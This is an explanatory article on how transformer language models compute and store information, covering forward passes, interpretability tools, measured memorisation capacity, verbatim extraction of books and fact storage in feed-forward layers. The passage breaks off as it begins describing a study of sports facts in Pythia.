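# What computations transformer language models implement: lookup, compression or program-like functions

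## How a transformer computes its next word, and three descriptions of it

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Researchers at Google introduced the architecture in 2017, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on it. Each model has a fixed number of parameters, or weights, which are set during training and then stay the same for every text. Anyone who has the weights can repeat the computation exactly, but a list of billions of numbers explains very little. People have therefore described the computation as looking up stored text, compressing the training data, or running learned functions that behave like programs. These descriptions lead to different expectations about how a model will handle texts unlike anything in its training data.

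### One forward pass

A transformer processes the prompt "36+59=" as tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or symbols. In Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with about eight billion weights, every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*), so the prompt has four tokens: 36, +, 59 and =. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, turns these tokens into probabilities for the fifth. The account below follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) and leaves out normalisation steps and the signal for word order.

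The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) learned for that token during training. This step is literally a table lookup. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) treat this running sum, called the residual stream, as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets all layers exchange information.

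At the start, the vector above the last token contains "=" and nothing about 36 or 59. Attention heads bring that information over. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ yield a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one:

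$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h})}$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The sum covers only the current position and earlier ones, so no position receives information from later text. Suppose the scaled scores at "=" were 2, 0, 2 and 1 for the four tokens. The shares would be about 0.40, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.15. The head mixes the value vectors in these proportions, multiplies the mixture by a fourth learned matrix, and adds the outcome to the stream:

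$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + W_O\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j$$

A layer has many heads working in parallel, but few of them matter for a given task. In Llama 3 8B, for example, Nikankin and colleagues found that only a handful of heads had a large effect on arithmetic, and that each copied information from one number or from the operator to the final position.

After the heads comes a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately:

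$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_u g(r_u\cdot x)\,w_u$$

Each term of this sum is a neuron. The fixed vector $r_u$ determines which inputs make the neuron active, the nonlinear function $g$ (for instance one that sets negative numbers to zero) determines how active, and the fixed vector $w_u$ is what the neuron adds to the stream. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds strongly to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of those numbers. Current models use variants of these components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including the mixture-of-experts layers of DeepSeek-V3, which use only part of the feed-forward weights to process each token.

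Llama 3 8B repeats this pair of steps in 32 layers. A last matrix then converts the final vector at "=" into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the logit of 95 is 3 higher than that of 94, the model gives 95 about 20 times the probability of 94, since $e^3\approx 20$. Because every component only adds to the stream, the logit of 95 is a sum of contributions from the heads, the feed-forward layers and the original embedding. This lets researchers ask how much a single component contributed to an answer.

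### What training rewards

During training, an optimiser adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the cross-entropy loss, the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(t_{i+1}\mid t_1,\dots,t_i)$$

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if it gives it 0.01, the loss is 4.6. With base-2 logarithms the loss is in bits, which links it to code length, as the section on compression explains. Developers of chat assistants then train the model further with other objectives, so the formula covers only the first and largest stage of training.

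The loss depends only on the probabilities, so two networks that give the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one stores answers and the other calculates them. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) makes the related point that an objective based on fitting the training data does not specify what a model should do with data outside the training set. Observed behaviour is also inconclusive about whether models store or calculate answers, because large language models reproduce passages of their training text word for word under some prompts but also solve tasks for which they have had few or no examples.

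### Weights, activations and written answers

Weights are the same for every prompt, while activations are the numbers that the network computes for one particular prompt: the vectors in the residual stream, the attention shares and the output of each neuron. Changing "36" to "37" in a prompt changes the activations from that token onward but not the weights. This distinction affects what "stored" means. A model that completes a famous poem from its opening line must have the rest in its weights, but it can repeat a telephone number from earlier in the conversation by copying it through attention, so the repetition is not evidence that it memorised training data.

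*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) contrasts transformers, which process all positions of their input in parallel, with older recurrent networks, which processed words one after another. A forward pass therefore has as many sequential steps as the model has layers, however hard the question is. To write an answer, the system picks a token from the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs another pass. An answer of 200 tokens takes 200 passes, and each pass can use the tokens from earlier passes. Printing "6+9=15, carry 1" before the result gives the model a scratchpad, which it wouldn't have if it had to print 95 immediately.

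Claims about what transformers can or cannot compute often hold for one of these settings but not the other. Most of the detailed evidence is about the single pass. Barez and colleagues point out that current methods for finding circuits, the subsets of components that account for a behaviour, mostly explain one chosen token, and that behaviour spread over many tokens is still hard to trace.

### Probes, ablation and patching

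Later sections rely on three tools, and they support conclusions of different strength.

A **linear probe** is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. Nikankin and colleagues trained one for each layer and position in Llama 3 8B to pick the correct result out of 1,000 possible numbers. The probes were highly accurate only at the final position, from layer 16 onward, so the answer becomes readable there about halfway through the network. But Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that the network may never use what a probe can read. A powerful probe may even learn the task itself. One check is to train the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well, its accuracy reflects the probe more than the model.

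**Ablation** means overwriting a component's activation with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and measuring how much the model's performance drops. Nikankin and colleagues did this to everything outside the circuit they had proposed for arithmetic. What remained reached 96% of the full model's score on arithmetic prompts, so the circuit accounts for most of the behaviour. But ablation can make a component look less important than it is. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup heads, which become active when another head is removed. In one study it cites, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss.

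**Activation patching** replaces an activation from one prompt with the corresponding activation from another. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, illustrates this with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter saves the activations from the Eiffel Tower prompt, runs the Colosseum prompt with one of them inserted, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. If it does, the inserted activation carried information about which landmark the prompt is about. This method cannot detect information that the two prompts share, such as the fact that both ask for a location.

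The effect of a patch also depends on its direction. If an answer needs two components, inserting one correct activation into a run on the wrong prompt has no effect, while inserting one wrong activation into a correct run breaks the answer. If either component is enough alone, the one correct activation restores the answer and the one wrong activation has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat the two directions as separate tests, one of whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour and one of whether it is necessary to maintain it.

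Most experiments patch one component at a time, which can hide interactions. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, compared single patches with patches of two components at once in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. In 171 of 185 runs, the predicted interaction was more than ten times as visible under the double patch. This may do little harm in some cases. For one well-studied pair of heads in GPT-2 small, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run.

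### Three claims about the inside

With these terms, the three descriptions become claims about weights and activations.

- **Lookup.** The weights hold entries, each an input paired with its output, and the model answers by finding the entry that matches. Where no entry matches, the model has nothing reliable to return.
- **Compression.** The weights hold a shortened form of the training data, from which the model rebuilds text, sometimes with errors. The writer Ted Chiang's phrase "blurry JPEG of the web" expresses this view.
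- **Functions.** The weights implement mappings that apply to a whole class of inputs, including inputs absent from training. Elhage and colleagues take this view when they compare their work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

Suppose a model answers "36+59=" with 95. It could be looking the answer up in a table. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, few enough for a network with billions of weights to store, so even a perfect score on all of them would not rule out a table. The model could also be using a compressed record. Ignoring the order of the numbers cuts the 10,000 entries to 5,050, and the 100 sums of single digits plus a rule for carrying can replace them all. Or it could be using a general procedure for addition, which would also give correct answers for numbers that no training text contained. Telling these apart requires testing unusual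 inputs or intervening on the activations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) intervened on the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a mixture of memorised digit sums and rough estimation, which the section on addition examines.

A mixture would not be surprising, because the descriptions do not exclude one another. A lookup table is a trivial program that finds the matching entry and returns its output. The procedure for addition taught in school relies on a memorised table of digit sums.

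All three descriptions fit the smallest possible transformer. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, only an embedding matrix and an output matrix. It can use only the current token, so at best it approximates a table of how often each token follows each other token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the full table would have 2.5 billion entries. With vectors of 1,000 numbers, the two matrices contain 100 million numbers in total, so they compress the table by a factor of 25, with some loss of accuracy. The matrices also define a function that a program could compute in two steps.

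In larger models, the mixture can depend on the data. A good compressor of ordinary text would keep rules that cover many cases and store the exceptions separately. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives the example of penguins, which differ from other birds in many ways. A model that memorises penguins separately can keep its general rule about birds without distorting it to fit them. Compression may also preserve particular passages almost perfectly. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) counts a sequence as memorised when training has led the model to give it unusually high probability, and some but not all training data survive in this way with high fidelity.

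A model can use both recall and intermediate steps to produce even a single answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model might have stored a similar sentence, or it might have gone from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When they replaced the internal activity representing Texas with that for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which is strong evidence for the intermediate step. Their tracing also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, active at the same time. Examples like this are chosen from the method's successes, and it gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

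The descriptions are therefore rival explanations of particular behaviours, and they differ mainly in how many inputs one stored item applies to. A table entry for "226−68=" applies to one input. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 could apply to about 26,000 of the subtractions of numbers up to 1,000, and a procedure for subtraction would apply to all of them.

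## Storing whole sequences: what the size of a model allows

A lookup table for next-word prediction pairs each context with the token that should follow. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and the context is $n$ tokens long, a complete table needs $V^n$ entries. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and reads up to 1,024 of them at once, so a table of its full-length contexts would need

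$$50{,}257^{1{,}024}\approx 10^{4{,}814}$$

entries. The observable universe has roughly $10^{80}$ atoms, and the smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million weights.

Nearly all of these contexts are gibberish, but a table that left them out would still be enormous. If only two tokens could sensibly come next at each position, there would be $2^{1{,}024}$ contexts, or about $10^{308}$.

We can also count the possible tables. At 16 bits each, 124 million weights contain about 2 billion bits, so the network has at most $2^{2\text{ billion}}$ different settings. Even if a table gave only a yes or a no for each context, there would be $2^{10^{4{,}814}}$ different tables. Training can therefore produce only the tiny share of them that 2 billion bits can describe. One could in principle write down GPT-2's output for every input as an enormous table, but the weights cannot contain that table entry by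 entry.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses entirely by lookup. Its makers write down every typed conversation of a certain length in which one side replies sensibly. When a person types sentence A, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the person replies with C, it searches for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on. The machine would sound like an ordinary person, but Block held that it has no intelligence.

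Block used the machine to defend a position he called psychologism, on which the intelligence of behaviour depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in all actual and hypothetical circumstances and still differ in whether their behaviour is intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply, disputes the argument and attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes.

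For language models, we can set aside the question of intelligence and keep the distinction between what a system outputs and how it produces that output. No list of test questions can rule out a lookup table, because a large enough table would pass any test. The count above does rule out a table of all contexts, because such a table would not fit in the weights.

### Short keys and blended examples

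Smaller tables survive the count. An n-gram table uses only the last few tokens as its key. For a key $s$ and a next token $t$, it divides the number of times $t$ followed $s$ in the training text by the number of times $s$ occurred:

$$p(t\mid s)=\frac{N(s,t)}{N(s)}$$

GPT-2's vocabulary allows 50,257 one-token keys, 2.5 billion two-token keys and about 127 trillion three-token keys. But the table only needs rows for keys that occur, and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens cannot contain more than 15 trillion different keys of any given length. If a long key is missing, the system can use a shorter one.

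Some of what language models do fits this account. The transformer with no layers, described in the previous section, approximates a table with one-token keys. Larger models can also complete short stretches of text that were not in their training data, as one would expect if knowing common phrases were enough to do so. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* using OLMo 2 32B, which has public training data. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages written after its training ended, and it produced the next 10 tokens exactly in about 1.8% of cases.

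But the chat version of the same model can repeat a passage from the prompt equally well whether or not the passage was in its training data. An n-gram table could not do this, because after each short key it would return whatever usually followed that key in the training text, not what follows it in the prompt.

Models also use text from much further back than a short key reaches. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured how much of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* they could recover from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in pieces of 50 tokens. They recovered about 12.5% of the book when they prompted the model with the 50 tokens before each piece, and nearly 80% when they used the preceding 800. If the model used only the last seven tokens, for example, the extra 750 would have made no difference.

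Nearest-neighbour accounts drop the requirement of an exact match. They compare the current context $c$ with stored contexts $c_i$, and the tokens $t_i$ that followed the most similar ones get the most weight:

$$p(t\mid c)=\frac{\sum_i K(c,c_i)\,\mathbf{1}[t_i=t]}{\sum_i K(c,c_i)}$$

The function $K$, which measures similarity, is called a kernel. An attention head computes a blend of this form, with the exponential of the query-key score as its kernel. However, it blends over positions in the current prompt, whereas the nearest-neighbour account describes a blend over the training data.

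There is a mathematical argument that training produces a blend over the training data too. Take a network with a single output $f(x)$. In one small step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$, training example $i$ moves the weights by $-\eta\,\ell_i'\,\nabla f(x_i)$, where $\ell_i'$ is the slope of the loss on that example. For any other input $x$, this changes the output by about $-\eta\,\ell_i'\,\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x_i)$. Adding up all steps $s$ and examples $i$ gives

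$$f_{\text{end}}(x)\approx f_{\text{start}}(x)-\eta\sum_s\sum_i \ell_{i,s}'\;\nabla f_s(x)\cdot\nabla f_s(x_i)$$

The trained model's output is its output before training plus a weighted sum over the training examples, with gradient similarity as the kernel. The formula is more complicated for the optimisers that developers use in practice.

This argument proves less than it seems to, because it applies to any network trained in this way, including one that has learned to add perfectly. If the kernel is large only between sums with the same result, the blend gives correct answers. But all the addition then happens in the kernel, and we still have to ask how the network computes the kernel.

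A more informative test is whether stored text helps a model answer differently worded questions. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on text into which they had inserted chosen passages a set number of times, from 0 to 256. Some models received biographies in several paraphrases instead of exact copies. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better than the one trained on exact copies at giving a person's details from the name alone, at least when the biographies occurred often. This supports the view that models match questions to stored text by meaning rather than by wording.

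Their results on benchmark questions suggest the opposite. Inserting sentences from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, in one format did not help the models with the same items in another format. The models were even less accurate on those items than on items that had never been inserted. If the models blended examples by meaning, the insertions should have helped. The same network seems able to store some material in a form that carries over to new wordings and other material in a form tied to the original wording.

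### How many bits fit into the weights

All of these accounts require the model to store the examples, or at least statistics about them. In *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) proved that a transformer can memorise the answers to $N$ arbitrary sequences with about $\sqrt N$ parameters. Their construction is a lookup table. A feed-forward network turns each token into a number, one attention layer averages these numbers into an identification number for the whole sequence, and a second feed-forward network maps that number to the answer. The proof assumes that different tokens have clearly different vectors.

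The construction uses few parameters, but each needs about $\sqrt N$ bits of precision. A million sequences with yes-or-no answers would need on the order of 1,000 parameters with 1,000 bits each, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The total is about $N$ bits, and no design could need fewer, because there are $2^N$ ways to assign the answers. Real models store each weight in 16 or 32 bits at most, so their parameter count has to grow in proportion to the number of memorised answers.

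Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how many of those bits training actually uses. They first separate what a model has retained about particular training examples from what it has learned about the language in general. A text such as "What is $2^{100}$?" followed by the right answer is not necessarily memorised, since a model may be able to work it out. They therefore compare the trained model $\hat\theta$ with a reference model $\theta$ that stands for general knowledge of this kind of data. The unintended memorisation of a text $x$ is the number of bits by which the trained model shortens its code length, the number of bits needed to write the text down with a model's help:

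$$\mathrm{mem}(x)=\max\!\left(0,\;\log_2 p_{\hat\theta}(x)-\log_2 p_{\theta}(x)\right)$$

If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 150, the trained model has memorised 50 bits of it.

With ordinary text, the result depends on the choice of reference model. To avoid this, Morris and colleagues trained small models with GPT-2's architecture on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string carried 704. They increased the number of strings for each model until the number of memorised bits stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings.

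Across model sizes, models stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights (bfloat16) and 3.83 with 32-bit weights (float32). The paper gives a summary figure of about 3.6. Doubling the precision raised the measured capacity by only 9%. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the best way to pack the data.

Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, 8 billion parameters could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, which comes to

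$$\frac{8\times10^{9}\times 3.6}{15\times10^{12}}\approx 0.002\ \text{bits per training token.}$$

If the model needed just one bit per token beyond what general knowledge of the language supplies, storing about 0.2% of its training data would use all its capacity.

This is an extrapolation, because the capacity measurements stopped at about 20 million parameters, 400 times fewer than in Llama 3 8B, and used random tokens. As a partial check at larger sizes, Morris and colleagues used the capacity figures to predict how well a simple test based on the loss would detect whether a text had been in the training data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 on three sizes of dataset, and observed 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. The law is therefore reasonably accurate at that size, but an error of a factor of two at 8 billion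 parameters would not be surprising. Even twice the estimated capacity would be only 0.004 bits per token, still far too little to store the corpus. A later section covers what a model does once its data exceed its capacity, and also its capacity for facts, which other researchers put at around 2 bits per parameter.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-string experiment on models that had already been trained. When they updated all the weights of a model with 2.2 million parameters, it stored 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the earlier figure. They were mainly interested in LoRA adapters, which people use to customise a model with little compute. An adapter leaves the original weights frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to some of them. On the same small model, adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter.

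Adapters stored more data per parameter on the feed-forward layers than on the attention layers. With about 37,000 parameters each, a feed-forward adapter stored 3.06 bits per parameter and an attention adapter stored 2.03. The gap was much wider on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, where the figures were 2.27 and 0.53, although the attention adapters there were sensitive to the training settings. At 2 bits per parameter, a typical adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model, which has about 40 million parameters, could hold 10 megabytes of random data.

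The training method also affects how much of its capacity an adapter uses. Tan and colleagues planted secret two-digit codes in a training set for Qwen2.5-0.5B. An adapter trained on the correct answers stored 92% of the bits in these codes. When they used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for generating correct answers, the adapter stored none. The model almost never guessed a code, so it got hardly any rewards to learn from.

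### Books in the weights

An average of 0.002 bits per token doesn't show how a model distributes its capacity, and storing a few complete books would barely change that average. About 17 bits are enough to specify any of the 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary, so a novel of 100,000 tokens takes 1.7 million bits without compression. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters could hold about 150,000 such novels if it stored nothing else.

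In a 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues looked for such books in 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They took 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers have used as training data. For overlapping passages of each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. This probability is usually tiny because it is the product of 50 token probabilities. Even if each correct token has a probability of 90%, the product is only about 0.5%. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%.

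Llama 3.1 70B passed this threshold on only about 0.6% of randomly chosen sequences from Books3. Most of the 200 books were hardly recoverable from any of the models. But for Llama 3.1 70B, the passages that passed covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and about 49% of *The Alchemist*. The table gives the share of two books that Cooper and colleagues recovered at stricter thresholds. All three models had Books3 in their training data.

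| Model | *Harry Potter*, probability ≥ 1% | *Harry Potter*, ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, ≥ 1% | *Sandman Slim*, ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Given only the opening words of *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B generated nearly the whole book, with a similarity to the original of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers call this an extreme case. When their paper was written, two US courts had held that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, and had not been receptive to the argument that a model is a derivative work of those books.

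The model could not plausibly have produced passages this long without having stored them. Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended, and only copyright notices and popular quotations came anywhere near the threshold.

Other researchers are more sceptical of extraction as evidence. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an experiment that tests whether a small OLMo model can still complete 1,000 memorised sequences when every exact copy of them is removed from its training data. The experiment follows up an earlier finding that models sometimes complete a text word for word even when their training data contains no exact copy of it. Cooper and colleagues (2026) reply that such work overlooks near-copies, which remain in the data after the exact copies are removed. Morris and colleagues found that their models, trained on a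 large dataset without duplicates, reproduced training text no more often than new text. This does not contradict the results on *Harry Potter*, because a popular book has many duplicates on the web.

The 2026 paper proposes settling such disputes by always comparing training text with similar text that the model cannot have memorised. On Wikipedia passages, OLMo 2 32B reproduced the next 10 tokens in 7.5% of cases for training text and 1.8% for new text, so about a quarter of the matches on training text would be expected without any memorisation. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and about 0.04%, so almost all of the longer matches on training text reflected memorisation.

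Cooper and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 70B had memorised books by comparing each one with a newer book by the same author. They counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage in the newer book, after removing quotations from older sources. By this standard, the model had memorised 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and practically none of *Killer Instinct*.

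These percentages are based on very low probability thresholds, between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. Generating a passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would take about $3\times10^{21}$ attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that one could expect to obtain word for word falls from 68.5% to 12.3%. Only this smaller share behaves like a lookup table, which returns an entry when given the right key. For the rest, the training text has raised the probability of the right words without making the passage retrievable, which better fits a lossy compressed record.

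Requiring an exact match can also miss stored text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had no chance of reproducing exactly but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five token changes. The most likely version differed from the original by a single token.

### Why some passages and not others

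Models store some passages whole mainly because those passages are repeated in the training data. Suppose a model can use 1,000 bits of capacity to store a passage, and this lowers its loss by 1,000 bits each time the passage occurs. For the same capacity, the total reduction over training is 1,000 bits if the passage occurs once and 100,000 bits if it occurs 100 times. A model with limited capacity therefore lowers its loss most by storing text that occurs often.

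Measurements are consistent with this. In *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues randomised how often each passage occurred to separate the effect of repetition from that of the passage itself. More copies led to more memorisation, and larger models needed fewer copies. With 16 copies of a biography in 100 billion tokens of training text, the 8-billion-parameter model filled in a missing detail with close to 100% accuracy when the prompt contained the rest of the biography. The model memorised less when they spread the same number of copies over 500 billion tokens, so memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the whole corpus.

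von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, inserted book excerpts between 1 and 128 times into the training data of a 3-billion-parameter model. A single copy was not enough for verbatim recall. With more copies the number of recoverable passages rose quickly at first and then more slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies. They trained a second model to fill in missing middle parts, which meant cutting each copy of an excerpt at different points. For passages of 32 tokens, this model started more slowly but overtook the first at 128 copies.

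Fine-tuning follows a similar pattern. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) counted how often runs of eight tokens from a sequence occurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data, and concluded that this repetition affects whether the model memorises the sequence. The count was less useful for a collection of company emails, where headers and disclaimers recur in nearly every message.

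Memorization depends on more than repetition. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) found that simple, easily compressed text needs fewer copies to be memorized. They also found that a model with a billion parameters retained some complex sequences that apparently appeared only once in its training data. Some of these seemed to be forgotten partway through training but reappeared later, and adding random noise to the weights could also recover them. However, the training data may have contained near-copies, since the printed examples include a chatbot's stock reply and a website disclaimer, which often exist in many slightly different versions. They repeated the analysis without sequences that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with other training text, but looser variants could have passed that filter.

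This is compatible with *Hubble*, where passages inserted only in the first quarter of training had left no measurable trace by the end. Wei and colleagues report averages over all inserted passages, while Duan and colleagues describe a small minority that persisted. In *Hubble*, passages inserted only in the last quarter were also easier to recover than passages spread over the whole of training, so what a finished model has stored depends partly on the order of its data.

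Developers can also prevent most verbatim storage. The loss used to train *Apertus* (2025), a pair of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, skips some of the tokens in each passage, so the models are never trained to predict every token in a long run. The developers inserted book excerpts into the training data up to 128 times, then prompted the models with as many as 5,000 tokens of the original text. Neither model reproduced the continuations any better than chance similarity would explain.

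## Storing facts in the feed-forward layers

A model that has stored a fact, rather than a passage of text, can produce it in response to prompts with many different wordings. For example, it should answer "basketball" to both "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "Which sport made Michael Jordan famous?" Many researchers think such facts are stored in the feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer.

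### Neurons as keys and values

Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds $g(r_u\cdot x)\,w_u$ to the residual stream, where $x$ is the vector already in the stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) calls the input vector $r_u$ a key and the output vector $w_u$ a value. The better $x$ matches a neuron's key, the more of that neuron's value the layer adds. An attention head also compares keys and blends values, but it computes them from the prompt, while a neuron's key and value are weights that stay the same for every text.

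Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model to find out what the keys match, and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each neuron most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial. For example, one neuron responded to texts ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers the patterns more often concerned a topic, such as television shows.

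The values were harder to interpret. Multiplying a value by the model's output matrix gives a score for each token, and the researchers compared the top-scoring token with the one that followed the text that activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never matched in the lowest ten layers, and matched for at most 3.5% of neurons in higher layers. Random guesses would match 0.0004% of the time, so the values carry information about the next token, but few neurons behave like a stored pair of context and next word.

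If a feed-forward layer is a lookup table, it blends hundreds of partial matches instead of returning a single entry. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every one of its neurons.

### Two facts in one matrix

Blending lets a layer store more facts than it has neurons, but the facts then interfere with one another. A matrix without any nonlinear function is enough to show this. To store that key $k_i$ goes with value $v_i$, we form the matrix $v_ik_i^\top$, and we add up these matrices for all the facts to get $W$. Multiplying $W$ by one of the keys gives

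$$Wk_i=v_i\,(k_i\cdot k_i)+\sum_{t\ne i}v_t\,(k_t\cdot k_i)$$

The first term is the right answer and the sum is interference from the other facts.

Suppose the key for Michael Jordan is $(1,\,0)$ and the key for Babe Ruth is $(0.6,\,0.8)$. Let the value for basketball be $(1,\,0)$ and the value for baseball $(0,\,1)$. Then

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Jordan's key returns $(1,\,0.6)$, a score of 1 for basketball and 0.6 for baseball. Ruth's key returns $(0.6,\,1)$. The correct sport scores higher in both cases, but the other sport still scores 0.6 because the keys overlap.

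Adding a second baseball player, Aaron Judge, with the key $(0.6,\,-0.8)$ makes the layer give the wrong answer for Jordan. His key has an overlap of 0.6 with each baseball player's key, so the layer returns 1 for basketball and 1.2 for baseball. A nonlinear function can fix this. If the layer squares each match before weighting the values, each overlap of 0.6 shrinks to 0.36, so baseball gets only 0.72 while basketball still gets 1.

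Giving each fact its own neuron, with a threshold that only the right key passes, would remove the interference but use many neurons. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a layer that, given any two of a subject, a relation and an answer, returns the third. The layer has three neurons for every possible pair of subject and answer, so it would need 300,000 neurons for 1,000 subjects and 100 possible answers.

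Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, designed a layer that approximates the squared match and lets facts share neurons. For $F$ facts, $m$ neurons and vectors of length $d$, they proved that the right answer beats every wrong one by at least

$$1-C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}}$$

where $C$ is a constant and the keys and values point in evenly spread directions. To keep this margin positive, the number of weights, which is proportional to $md$, has to grow in proportion to $F\log F$. No design with a fixed number of bits per weight can improve on that rate, because picking one of $F$ answers takes $\log_2F$ bits. For a million facts, $F\log_2F$ is about 20 million, while the keys alone would take 4 billion weights if every fact had its own neuron and vectors had 4,096 numbers.

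In a transformer, the margin has to be well above zero because attention passes the layer a noisy version of the key. An earlier construction in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) showed a trade-off between how many facts a layer stores and how well the rest of the transformer can use them.

Garcia and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer to answer questions about who wrote which books, using a fact-storing layer whose weights they kept frozen. They could change 10% of the facts by swapping in a new layer, with almost no errors. The best existing editing method scored 0.55 on the same test, where 1 is perfect. A transformer can therefore use a feed-forward layer as a replaceable memory, although ordinary training may not separate facts from the rest of the model so cleanly. Trained layers do store facts more compactly, since the best constructed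 layers needed 6 to 10 times as many weights.

### From a name to a sport

In *Fact Finding* (2023), the interpretability team at Google DeepMind traced real facts in the model Pythia 2.8B. They chose 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Each prompt contained one example about golf, followed by a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

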